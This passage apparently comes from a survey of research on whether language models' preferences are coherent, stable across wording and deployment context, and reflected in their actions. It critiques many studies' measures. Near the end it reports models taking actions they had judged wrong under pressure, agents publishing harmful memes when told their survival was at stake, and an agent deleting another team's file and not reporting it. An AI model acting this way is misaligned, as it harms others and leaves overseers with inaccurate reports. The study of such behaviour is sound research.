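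Some of those reversals are also compatible with a single ranking. A fall in win rate from 0.90 to 0.85 fails the strict test, although the ladder option wins comfortably both times and there is no cycle. A Thurstonian model allows such a fall if an improvement makes an option's appeal more variable. If the gap in mean utility grows from 1 to 1.2 while the sum of the variances grows from 1 to 4, the win rate drops from 84 to 73 per cent. To account for chance variation, Chawla and colleagues compared their models' reversals with simulated choices from one noisy ranking. Ajayi and colleagues define similar checks in an appendix, including a count of curves that cross the halfway mark more than once, but do not report the results.

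### Scores by size and reasoning mode

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. That figure is high partly because the researchers had already discarded ladders that GPT-5.5 could not order. Strict monotonicity averaged 59.5 per cent across the 16 model configurations.

Six models ran with reasoning both off and on. The table shows their strict monotonicity and the percentage of curves with a significant upward trend.

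| Model | Strict, reasoning off | Strict, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

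The three GPT-5.4 models provide the only comparison of sizes within a family. Mini, the middle size, scored highest both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised all three models' scores, and Nano, the smallest, scored 17 points higher with reasoning than Standard, the largest, did without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. However, reasoning lowered the score of Z.AI's GLM-4.5 by almost nine points.

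The comparison between modes is imperfect. In reasoning mode, the prompt also told the models to take their time, and the researchers capped output at 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and 3,000 for the others. They left out answers they could not parse. The lower cap may have cut some reasoning short, so the GPT-5.4 figures may not show what longer reasoning would do.

The study's most concrete example of a failure also comes from GLM-4.5. When Ajayi and colleagues compared each step of the happiness ladder with saving one alligator, the model chose happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. More happiness should not make the alligator more appealing, but the wording could explain both drops. Step 4 is the original short sentence, while its neighbours describe the feeling at length, and step 7 introduces the involuntary tears. Ajayi and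 colleagues can reply that GLM-4.5 without reasoning ordered the steps correctly in 98.6 per cent of direct comparisons, so it could tell which was better. However, the difference in happiness is obvious in a direct comparison and much less obvious when each step is compared with saving an alligator.

### Differences between kinds of value

Without reasoning, average strict monotonicity ranged from 38 per cent for outcomes about personal freedom to 68 per cent for those about life and species. With reasoning, the same two categories scored 39 and 89 per cent, so the gap grew from 30 points to 50. In GPT-5.4 Standard, reasoning raised the score for life and species from 56 to 90 per cent, but the score for religion only from 7 to 10.

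Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which are sharper over religion and freedom than over saving lives. They also infer that reasoning can bring out an order the model already has but cannot create one, because the weakest categories did not gain the most. The comparison between models is evidence against this inference, since Nano had the lowest score of the six and gained the most.

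The categories are also uneven in size. Of the 100 ladders, 29 are about US politics, four about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion. The score for religion therefore rests on one original outcome and six variations of it, which is too little to show that models are less consistent about religion in general.

### Flat curves

The definition of strict monotonicity uses "less than or equal to", so a flat curve meets it. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 0.5 at every step and would therefore score 100 per cent.

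No model in the study was that unresponsive, but ties were probably common. The researchers ran the trials at temperature 0, so each model gave its most probable answer instead of sampling among several. Repeated trials in the same order should therefore mostly agree, which pushes win rates towards 0, 0.5 and 1. A model that answers firmly will often have the same win rate at several steps in a row.

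Opus 4.6 had the highest strict score and the smallest share of curves with an upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues point out that its curves were notably flat. In the prediction exercise, shuffling the step numbers left only one useful piece of information, which was the comparison statement the model saw. Predictions based on that statement had an accuracy of about 0.76 for Opus 4.6 and 0.53 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super without reasoning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many of Opus 4.6's choices evidently depended on the comparison statement and hardly at all on the step.

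The problem also appears across the 16 configurations, where those that passed the strict monotonicity test more often tended to have a smaller share of curves with an upward trend (correlation about −0.54). Reasoning also reduced this share in all six models that ran both with and without it. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves, but probably not all of it, because the advantage of real over shuffled step numbers grew with reasoning in four of the six models.

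A flat curve is not necessarily a fault. If the alternative is a large fall in global poverty, a sensible model will reject ten minutes of happiness however intense, and the curve will stay at zero. Ties can also be defended on philosophical grounds. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes having no overall preference between two items and still having none after one improves slightly. Someone torn between two very different careers might remain torn after one offered a little more money.

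If a model has no preference between two options, a forced choice hides this. *Mind the Gap* allowed neutral answers. Llama 3.1 models still named an option most of the time, while 8-billion-parameter Mistral 3 models were neutral in nearly all the scenarios designed to reveal their preferences. When forced to choose, a model with no preference may answer by position, which gives a tie, or follow some detail of the wording, which can give a drop. A tie passes the strict test and a drop fails it, though in both cases the model has no preference for the improvement to strengthen.

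Other researchers count it against a model when its choice stays the same as the stakes change. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in six scenarios. In five, the highest-scoring move carried a consequence, such as shutdown or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, a lower-scoring move earned free time. They classified 26 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario as showing no trade-off, and only 5 as showing meaningful coherence. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the highest-scoring move at every severity of shutdown. They counted this as no trade-off, but it would pass a test of strict monotonicity, and the model may have valued the points more than avoiding shutdown. Neither rule can distinguish a firm preference from indifference to the improvement. A fairer score would use only comparisons in which the model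 changes its choice at some point on the scale.

### The base model

The base version of GLM-4.5 has the lowest strict score, 10.1 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues see the contrast with the post-trained version as strong evidence that a base model is a mixture of many possible personas and that post-training selects from them.

However, the researchers tested the two versions differently. They scored the base model by the log-probabilities it assigned to the answers, and the other models by counting their written answers. Log-probabilities vary continuously, so exact ties are rare and a curve fails if it dips even slightly. Seven untied values in random order would rise throughout only once in 5,040 cases, or 0.02 per cent of the time. A model that ignored the ladder could therefore score close to zero when tested on log-probabilities and 100 when tested on written answers.

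The base model did well on the looser measures, with an upward trend in 87.4 per cent of curves and an R² of 0.964, nearly the highest in the study. An appendix describes its trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with the 87.4 per cent figure because the trend test counts only upward movement. Post-training may well make preferences more orderly, but this comparison does not establish how much. Scoring both versions by log-probability would have been more informative.

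### What this leaves of the claim about capability

The strict scores are good evidence that larger models are not always more coherent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning, although *AI Revealed Preferences* lists their scores on a general capability index as 12 and 57. But three sizes from one family cannot show that there is no trend, particularly if distillation from larger models shaped the smaller ones. Ajayi and colleagues say only that size alone does not seem to determine coherence.

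One of the paper's own measures does rise with model size. In direct comparisons between steps, Nano, Mini and Standard were correct 95.8, 98.4 and 99.0 per cent of the time without reasoning, and 98.5, 99.2 and 99.4 per cent with it. The number of ladders ordered with no errors rose from 24 to 56 to 70 without reasoning. Larger models in this family are better at recognizing that an option has improved, but they do not consistently carry that recognition over to comparisons with other options.

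When the improvement is plain, small models also prefer the improved option. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between pairs of investment portfolios in which one had both a higher expected return and a lower risk. After correction for position, every model, including those with 8 billion parameters, favoured the better portfolio in every pair. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio should not change the odds between the original two, but it did. In both families with two sizes from the same generation, the odds changed more in the larger model. On a scale where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 scored 0.920 at 8 billion parameters and 0.763 at 70 billion, and Qwen3 scored 0.644 at 8 billion and 0.322 at 14 billion. Stronger preferences may lower the score, because they can enlarge the absolute shift in log-odds on which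 it depends.

The best evidence for a trend comes from *AI Revealed Preferences*, in which 20 models chose which of two questions to answer and then had to answer it. Preference cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. When the researchers excluded models that tended strongly to choose by position, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for these questions, and for a set of occupational tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero. They prefer the results that include all the models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but a model that stops choosing by position has not necessarily acquired more consistent values.

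## Whether values hold across wording, answer length and deployment

A model can rank options coherently and still rank them differently when asked in another way. People word the same question differently, want a one-line verdict or a long discussion, and may need the answer for a school essay or a social media post. A model with consistent values should take much the same position each time. These changes are milder than asking a model to judge an essay instead of writing one, or asking the question after a long conversation.

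Most researchers who study such changes did not set out to compare weak models with strong ones. The few comparisons by model size have conflicting results, partly because researchers measure consistency in different ways.

### Wording, format and language

Moore and colleagues cite earlier work in which small edits to the end of a question, such as an extra space, greatly changed models' answers to personality tests. That work covered only models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Moore and colleagues tested mostly larger models, on about 8,000 questions, counting translations. GPT-4 wrote the questions, their paraphrases and their versions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Some topics, such as euthanasia in the United States, were controversial in the country concerned, and others, such as Thanksgiving, were not.

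Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. On the scale where 0 means no change and about 0.46 means a complete reversal, 84 people averaged 0.29 across related questions on one topic, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 0.19. Llama 3's scores varied widely by topic, with about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, whereas for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17 per cent. Most models were somewhat less consistent when they wrote open-ended answers than when they picked an option.

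The comparison with people favours the models because Moore and colleagues used each person's definite answer but the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers. A model that moves from 60–40 in favour to 60–40 against has reversed its preferred answer, but its inconsistency score is only about 0.07. A person who made the same reversal would score 0.46.

This also complicates their finding that base models are steadier than post-trained ones. The base version of Llama 3 averaged 0.12 across related questions and never exceeded 0.20 on any topic. A model with no clear opinions would produce the same pattern, because its probabilities would stay near the middle whatever the question. The post-trained version may have scored worse on euthanasia because it gave firmer answers that conflicted with one another. It was the only post-trained model that did better than its base version when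 questions were paraphrased.

Moore and colleagues did not test whether capability affects consistency. They left open whether their findings hold across model sizes, because smaller models had trouble formatting their answers. They suggest that larger models may show less of the inconsistency that others reported in small models. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing studies that used different questions and measures.

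### Short and long answers

A person with a dilemma may ask a model for a verdict or a list of considerations, and both should reflect the same priorities. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether they do, using 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosure is associated with values such as honesty and courage, and silence with privacy and independence.

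For the short answers, each model chose an action, and Nair and Wang treated the choice as a match between two teams of values. They used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games, to estimate the strength of each of 301 values from these matches. For the long answers, they told each model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument. Values that tended to appear earlier received higher scores.

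The scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly, and post-training improved the agreement modestly. Long answers of different lengths were also inconsistent, although lists of 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched lists of 5. Agreement between lengths was generally lower on 63 survey questions about subjects such as crime, health and automation than on the everyday dilemmas.

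Some of this disagreement probably comes from measurement noise. Nair and Wang also had each model write ten long answers to the same prompt, and the value scores from these repeats did not fully agree either. Agreement was especially low for OLMo 7B, which also showed a weak correlation between short and long answers. Noise in either format's scores limits how strongly the two sets of scores can correlate. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.5 in both formats, the correlation between formats should be about 0.5 even when the underlying priorities are identical.

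The formats also measure different things. A choice of action shows which considerations determined the model's decision, while a list shows which ones the model put first, though a model may fail to follow the instruction about how to order the list.

Here the post-trained models were more consistent than the others, the reverse of what Moore and colleagues found. The difference between the two studies' measures can explain this. A model with no firm priorities keeps its answer probabilities near the middle, which counts as consistent in Moore and colleagues' study. In this study, the same model produces two unrelated rankings of values, which counts as inconsistent.

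Nair and Wang tested base and post-trained versions of five model families, but their results give no evidence about capability because every model had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

### Deployment context

Mazeika and colleagues found that rewording, translation and unrelated text before the question made little difference to how a model ranked outcomes. Those changes left the model's task the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task by asking five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They compared these choices with the ones the models made when given only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens within the task before choosing.

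The study used 50 outcomes, mostly adapted from the original list, and tested every pair ten times in each order. The broad ranking changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Whatever they were writing, models preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it. But on average across models, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The changes were larger among similar outcomes, such as preventing one death in Europe or in South Asia, than among world events, which range from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war.

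The table shows how much each model's ranking changed between contexts. The exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their utilities, and the last column shows that rate's largest value across the five contexts divided by its smallest.

| Model | Rank changes that were significant (%) | Average change in rank (places out of 50) | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 2.7 | 1.69× |
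| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4 | 1.5 | 2.15× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6 | 2.9 | 2.49× |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4 | 3.0 | 2.33× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0 | 2.6 | 3.68× |

Trhlik and colleagues ran a similar test in which the models compared 15 countries on matters such as democracy, culture and "vibes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. The researchers write that sensitivity "appears to track capability", which would mean values become less consistent as models become more capable.

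The table does not support that reading very well, because a significance test detects a shift more easily when a model's choices are less noisy. Outcomes moved about as far in Llama 3.1 8B's ranking as in Claude's, but far fewer of the changes were significant. Between the two Llama models, the average change in rank fell from 2.7 places to 1.5 while the share of significant changes rose. Noise lowers the share of significant changes but raises the average change, since it moves outcomes up and down a ranking by itself, so neither column isolates the effect of context.

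In a further run of the country test, Trhlik and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B from reasoning before it chose. Its answers then agreed more often across the two orders of the options. With less noise, the number of significant differences between contexts rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, even though the shifts in the ranking became smaller.

The exchange rates are better evidence for their view, because they measure the size of a shift and Claude's changed most. But they are fragile, because Trhlik and colleagues measured every utility relative to the outcome "no change", so a context that changes how a model rates the status quo changes all the exchange rates at once. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because its only five models, though they range in capability, come from four developers and differ in many ways besides size.

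It is also debatable whether the context is irrelevant. A model scripting a video blog is writing in the user's voice, and a good writer sounds different on Reddit than in a newspaper. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants. If stronger models match genres better, they will look less consistent on this test for a reason that has little to do with their values.

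Some of the changes, however, are hard to dismiss as differences in style. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. A developer who tested only the bare question would have missed this. In the country test, all five models favoured richer countries more under the bare question than on average across contexts, so it was not a neutral baseline either.

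Trhlik and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for Llama 3.3 70B to check that these effects were larger than those of wording. Three of 30 comparisons changed significantly, compared with 22 of 60 when the context changed. They ran this check on only one model, so it cannot show whether the gap between the effects of wording and context grows with model size.

A single irrelevant sentence can also have a large effect on a model's answers. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked models to fill in "he" or "she" for a mechanic whose gender the text left open. Without context, the choices correlated with cultural stereotypes. When a sentence about the customer's car came first, the correlation weakened or disappeared, and the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. The experiment covers inferences about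 gender, which are at most related to values, and it tests sensitivity to context rather than capability.

### Tone and personality across contexts

Trhlik and colleagues also ran an exploratory experiment on free writing. Nine models each produced 2,500 texts on 100 topics across the same five contexts. Automatic classifiers scored the texts on six emotions, such as joy and fear, and five personality dimensions, such as openness. None of these 11 traits is a value, but the experiment shows how a comparison between models can depend on context.

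For each trait, they ranked the nine models within each context and then measured how well the five rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's W. To compute it, one adds up each model's ranks across the contexts. If the contexts agree perfectly, the totals run from 5 for the model that always comes first to 45 for the one that always comes last. If the rankings are unrelated, the totals bunch around 25. With m contexts and n models,

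W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average. Perfect agreement gives 1, and five random rankings give about 0.2. The mean across the 11 traits was 0.66, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.58 between the rankings from any two contexts. It ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise.

Kendall's W depends only on the order of the models, so it can be high even when every model's scores change. If a video script made all nine models more joyful by the same amount, their order would not change and W would still be 1. Trhlik and colleagues therefore also divided the variation in average scores by source. Differences between models and shifts that the models shared between contexts each accounted for about 40 per cent. The remaining 19.8 per cent came from the interaction of model and context, meaning that the same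 context moved different models by different amounts or in different directions.

These figures make the differences in behaviour seem larger than they were. The typical text differed from a reference text on the same topic by about 0.3 percentage points on a trait, so a tiny change could reorder the models. Rank stability showed no clear pattern by model size. The average variation in rank was 3.2 places for Qwen3 8B and 3.4 for Qwen3 32B, and 3.2 and 3.1 for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the steadiest rank here, although it was the most sensitive model in the value test.

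### Tighter clusters of answers

Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that larger models have more concentrated values. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes, in 625 invented situations. They converted the answers into scores on ten values, such as security and achievement, and plotted each model's scores as a cloud of points. Later and larger Qwen models generally formed tighter clouds. For Qwen2.5, the spread was 0.210 at 3 billion parameters, 0.083 at 7 billion and 0.069 at 14 billion. For Qwen3, it was 0.169 at 4 billion and 0.079 at 8 billion.

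This compares sizes within a generation, so it is more informative about capability than a comparison across companies. The trend does not hold in every family. Tencent's Hunyuan had a wider spread at 7 billion parameters than at 4 billion, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each had a wider spread than their "mini" versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had the widest spreads of the models listed, at 0.453 and 0.480. Zhang and colleagues also measured the spread after compressing the ten scores into two dimensions with UMAP, which aims to keep similar points together but can distort how spread out a group of points is.

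Even an accurate measure of clustering would not show that a model's values are robust. Spread measures how much answers vary over a chosen set of queries, whereas robustness depends on how far the whole cluster moves when something such as a prompt pushes on it. Qwen2.5 7B had one of the smaller spreads, yet a prompt aimed at its score for power raised that score from 0.44 to 0.85. A model's answers could also cluster tightly because it is unresponsive and ticks the same box every time.

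Zhang and colleagues separately measured how models responded to pressure by making the described situation more extreme in steps. Prompts about social norms and hierarchy affected the most values. Scores for power, stimulation and pleasure changed easily, while those for benevolence and concern for all people hardly changed. Asking models to reason step by step reduced their overall sensitivity from 1.58 to 1.39 on the study's scale but made them about 13 per cent more sensitive to prompts about risk. This is a mixed result if reasoning counts as a form of capability. The figures pool several models, so they can't be used to tell whether sensitivity changes with model size.

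### Consistency on questions about facts and logic

Some tests of general consistency compare model sizes more cleanly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions and tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning and had the models answer without random sampling. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all the wordings.

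On average, larger models were steadier, and so were models that reasoned. On school mathematics problems, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7 per cent in the smallest model to 4.1 per cent in the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model was slightly steadier than the 32-billion one on three of the four sets of questions. The Qwen Team distilled the 14-billion model but not the 32-billion one, so the two differ in training as well as size.

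This tests capability but does not measure values, and there is reason to doubt that the result carries over, because a question about euthanasia, for example, has no agreed answer for better models to converge on. Faghih and colleagues labelled answers as correct or incorrect, with a third label for factual questions the model did not attempt. A model that is nearly always right must therefore be consistent, and accuracy on the school problems rose from 63 to 94 per cent. Being wrong every time also counts as consistent. On a set of obscure factual questions, the smallest Qwen3 never answered the original wording correctly and had the lowest mismatch rate in the family.

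Some tests of logical consistency give the opposite result. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. One test checks whether a model that accepts "a golden retriever is a dog" also accepts "a golden retriever is a mammal". In Google's Gemma 3, the pass rate fell from 79.7 per cent in the smallest model to 45.2 per cent in the largest. Pass rates also fell with size in Llama 3 and Qwen3, and in all three families on a related test of transitivity. On a test of negation, pass rates stayed near 20 per cent at every size.

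The test's scoring explains much of the decline. Let p be the model's rescaled probability for "dog" and q its probability for "mammal". The score is 1 − p(1 − q), and a model passes if its score exceeds 0.75, which is the score when both probabilities are one half. When p is 0.2, the model passes whatever q is. When p is 0.9, it passes only if q is above about 0.72. A weak model that barely connects golden retrievers with dogs can therefore pass more easily than a strong model that makes the connection.

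Larger Gemma models gave less probability to the broad word and more to the specific one, which is also the more natural way to finish the sentence. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their tests compare models of different sizes, but they don't measure values or include the post-trained models that people usually consult about values.

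## Whether models judge and act by the values they state

A language model may say that lying is wrong but fail to recognize a lie, or tell one itself. It may also write an answer and later condemn it, or call an action wrong and then take it when working as an agent. Few researchers who study these failures set out to compare small models with large ones, but their results include six sizes of Qwen3 and successive versions of some commercial models.

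### Writing a case and then judging it

*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 models' judgments match their own writing. The researchers began with 158 principles on subjects such as physical safety, the rule of law and benevolence. For each principle, a model wrote about 100 short cases, each with a user's question, an answer, and a label for whether the answer was meant to comply with the principle or violate it. The researchers asked for roughly equal numbers of the two kinds. For physical safety, a compliant answer might advise precautions around strangers, and a violating one might suggest violent revenge.

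The researchers then cleared the context, removing the model's earlier instructions and the label. They showed the model the principle, the question and the answer without saying who wrote them, and asked whether the answer complied with the principle.

Self-review consistency (SRC) is the share of cases in which the model's judgment matches the label it gave when writing. The balanced version calculates this share separately for the two kinds of case and averages the results:

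balanced SRC = ½ (SRC for compliant cases + SRC for violating cases)

Qwen3-14B shows why the balanced score is needed. Its raw score is 93.49 per cent, but a judge that called every case compliant would have scored about 91 per cent, because only 9.23 per cent of the model's cases were violations. Its balanced score is 67.55 per cent. These figures imply that the model agreed with itself on more than 99 per cent of the compliant cases but only about 36 per cent of the violating ones.

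The table gives the scores for Qwen3 with Chinese prompts. The last column is calculated from the other three in the same way.

| Qwen3 model | Violating cases (%) | Raw SRC (%) | Balanced SRC (%) | Implied SRC for violating cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.93 | 89.49 | 74.21 | 51 |
| 1.7B | 23.22 | 79.39 | 56.23 | 13 |
| 4B | 9.68 | 90.20 | 50.92 | 2 |
| 8B | 22.62 | 85.08 | 67.32 | 35 |
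| 14B | 9.23 | 93.49 | 67.55 | 36 |
| 32B | 21.03 | 91.37 | 79.61 | 59 |
| 80B Instruct | 39.11 | 71.04 | 63.04 | 26 |
| 80B Thinking | 52.64 | 98.91 | 98.91 | 99 |

Balanced consistency does not rise steadily with size. Among the Qwen models, it falls from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then rises to 32 billion, and the 0.6-billion model scores higher than the 14-billion one. The 4-billion model's score is almost exactly what a judge would get by calling everything compliant. That model was also released later than the others, and the Qwen Team trained the 32-billion model differently from the smaller ones. Wu and colleagues group the 32-billion model with the reasoning models in their results but list it elsewhere as a model without reasoning, so it's unclear whether reasoning contributed to its higher score. The balanced scores of the four Mistral models don't rise steadily with size either,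 at 77.7 per cent for Tiny, 89.9 for Small, 82.3 for Medium and 86.9 for Large.

The largest contrast is between the two 80-billion-parameter models, with raw scores of 98.91 per cent for the Thinking version and 71.04 per cent for the Instruct version. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that explicit reasoning may support consistency, which would fit the gains most models made from reasoning on the ladder test. But they say the comparison does not isolate reasoning as the cause. Reasoning is also not necessary to do well on this test, since DeepSeek-V3.2 had a balanced score of 95.3 per cent without it.

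### Failing to write a violation

A label and a judgment can differ because the model wrote a real violation and then failed to condemn it, which is the inconsistency the test is meant to detect. But the model may also have tried to write a violation, produced something harmless, and then correctly judged it harmless.

In a blind audit of 200 mismatches, Wu and colleagues traced 164 (82 per cent) to cases that did not fit their intended label, and only 30 (15 per cent) to a judgment that reversed a correct label. Most of the other six were ambiguous. When a model had intended a violation but judged it compliant, the case was at fault 141 times out of 149. When it had intended a compliant answer but judged it a violation, 23 mismatches came from faulty writing and 24 from faulty judgment. Most of the 30 reversals were therefore acceptable answers that a model judged too harshly.

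The Qwen3 models lost nearly all their points on intended violations, so their scores probably depend mainly on how well they write answers that violate a principle. This is partly a matter of skill, because the model has to invent a situation in which the principle, such as one about contractual trust, applies and then write an answer that clearly breaks it. Planning before writing helps with this, which may be why the Thinking version did so much better.

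The score also depends partly on how readily a model writes harmful answers. Developers train chat models not to give harmful advice, and a model that strongly avoids it may write an answer that only weakly violates the value. The prompt made a strong violation harder to write by forbidding illegal content, violence, hate speech, privacy violations and politically sensitive material, even in the violating answers. Suggesting violent revenge, the paper's example of violating physical safety, would seem to break that rule. A model could therefore lose points because it followed the safety instructions or because its values were firm.

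In a second test, Wu and colleagues had all models judge the same 710 cases, half of them violations, without writing anything themselves first. The cases were difficult ones on which models had disagreed with themselves, and the researchers kept only those on which GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed agreed on the right label. The 80-billion Instruct model scored 94.2 per cent and the Thinking model 91.3, so the Instruct model's poor self-review score evidently did not come from a general inability to recognize violations.

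Size also had a clearer effect on these shared cases. Accuracy rose from 49.0 per cent in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 70.1 at 1.7 billion and 89.2 at 4 billion, then fluctuated, with 85.5 at 8 billion, 94.1 at 14 billion and 88.0 at 32 billion. The smallest model's figure is uncertain, because the same paper reports 56.1 per cent for it in a different experiment. The rise among the smaller models shows that, as size increases, they agree more often with three strong models on how to apply a stated principle, which is a kind of competence, but it doesn't show that they hold the principle more consistently.

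### Stated values and chosen actions

*VALCON* always shows the model the principle. A more direct test of whether a model acts by its values is to ask it which values it holds and then check whether its actions fit them.

This requires the stated values to be reasonably steady, and in small models they may not be. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model rated how closely it resembled the people described in 40 short portraits, and chose between two actions in each of 1,613 scenarios. The researchers asked every question ten times and counted the questions on which a model's answer changed.

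GLM4-9B changed its answer on all 40 portraits but on none of the scenarios. Llama 3 8B changed its answer on 77.5 per cent of the portraits and 29.3 per cent of the scenarios. Only Mistral 7B gave steady self-descriptions, but those changed considerably when the researchers reworded the questions.

Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options explains part of the difference, since the portraits used a six-point scale and the scenarios offered two actions. The measure is also strict, because a model that gives its usual answer 95 per cent of the time will still change its answer at least once in ten attempts on about 40 per cent of questions. Even so, a self-description that changes when the question is repeated is a poor standard for judging conduct, and a mismatch between the two is weak evidence about whether the model acts on its values. All four models are about the same size,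 so the study cannot show whether self-descriptions become steadier as models grow.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) covers a wider range of capability. It compares the values that four models state with the stances they take in 500 scenarios, where a stance can be for a value, against it or neutral. The score measures how accurately a model's stated values predict its behaviour, averaged across the three stances. A perfect match would score 1, and random stances score about 0.30.

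| Model | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

In the slow condition, the models deliberated in a structured way before acting. This made three of the four less faithful to their stated values, by about four points, and only Gemini more faithful. The more capable models showed no advantage in the fast condition, where Llama 3 8B matched Gemini 3 Flash and beat GPT-4o. This is weak evidence against a trend, because it comes from only four models, each from a different developer. But it suggests that size makes less difference than one might expect, since every model scored much closer to random than to perfect.

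These results seem to conflict with those from *VALCON*, where reasoning models did best, but the tasks are different enough for both to be right. Thinking helps a model produce a case that fits a given label. In a realistic scenario, it may also lead the model to find reasons to depart from a value it endorsed in the abstract, as people do, sometimes justifiably.

It would help to know how large the gap between stated values and actions is in people. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) criticizes an influential earlier study, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), for lacking a human comparison. Its own experiment used a game in which players choose a target to attack. The original model almost always attacked the target it had rated most likely to be secured, and fine-tuning on a small sample of human play reduced this by more than half. The experiment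 concerns beliefs more than values, but it shows that a little training can greatly change the gap between what a model states and what it does, without changing the model's size.

### Acting against a judgment under pressure

A model may also judge a particular action wrong and take it anyway. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 does this in scenarios that put it under some pressure to act badly. In 126 scenarios, the model took the action it had judged wrong 19 per cent of the time. It did so 10 per cent of the time without the pressure, and 58 per cent of the time when an operator explicitly ordered the action.

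About half of the gap therefore did not come from pressure, and a study without the middle condition would have overstated the effect of pressure. The increase from pressure is also uncertain, with a range of zero to 19 percentage points, although a finer measure based on the model's answer probabilities showed a small and more reliable effect. The researchers selected the scenarios by how the model had acted in them, so the 19 per cent does not estimate how often OLMo 3 acts against its judgment in general. According to the paper's title, post-training determines whether models act on their moral judgments.

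In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models acted as agents that had to choose which memes to publish. When the prompt told them that their economic survival was at stake, all ten chose the most harmful option more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. When shown the same memes in isolation and asked to judge them, the models called them harmful 88 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that pressure changes the models' preferences and not their ability to recognize harm. The models may instead be playing the desperate publisher that the prompt describes, which would do the same harm but reflect a change of role more than of values.

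The models also named the harm less often in their reasoning under pressure. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* found that GPT-4o-mini predicted other models' values better when it saw their explanations as well as their actions. Explanations may help less under pressure, however, because the model may not mention what matters.

### Cheating by agents

An AI agent can use tools and take many steps to finish a task, which gives it opportunities to cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't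 report the deletion.

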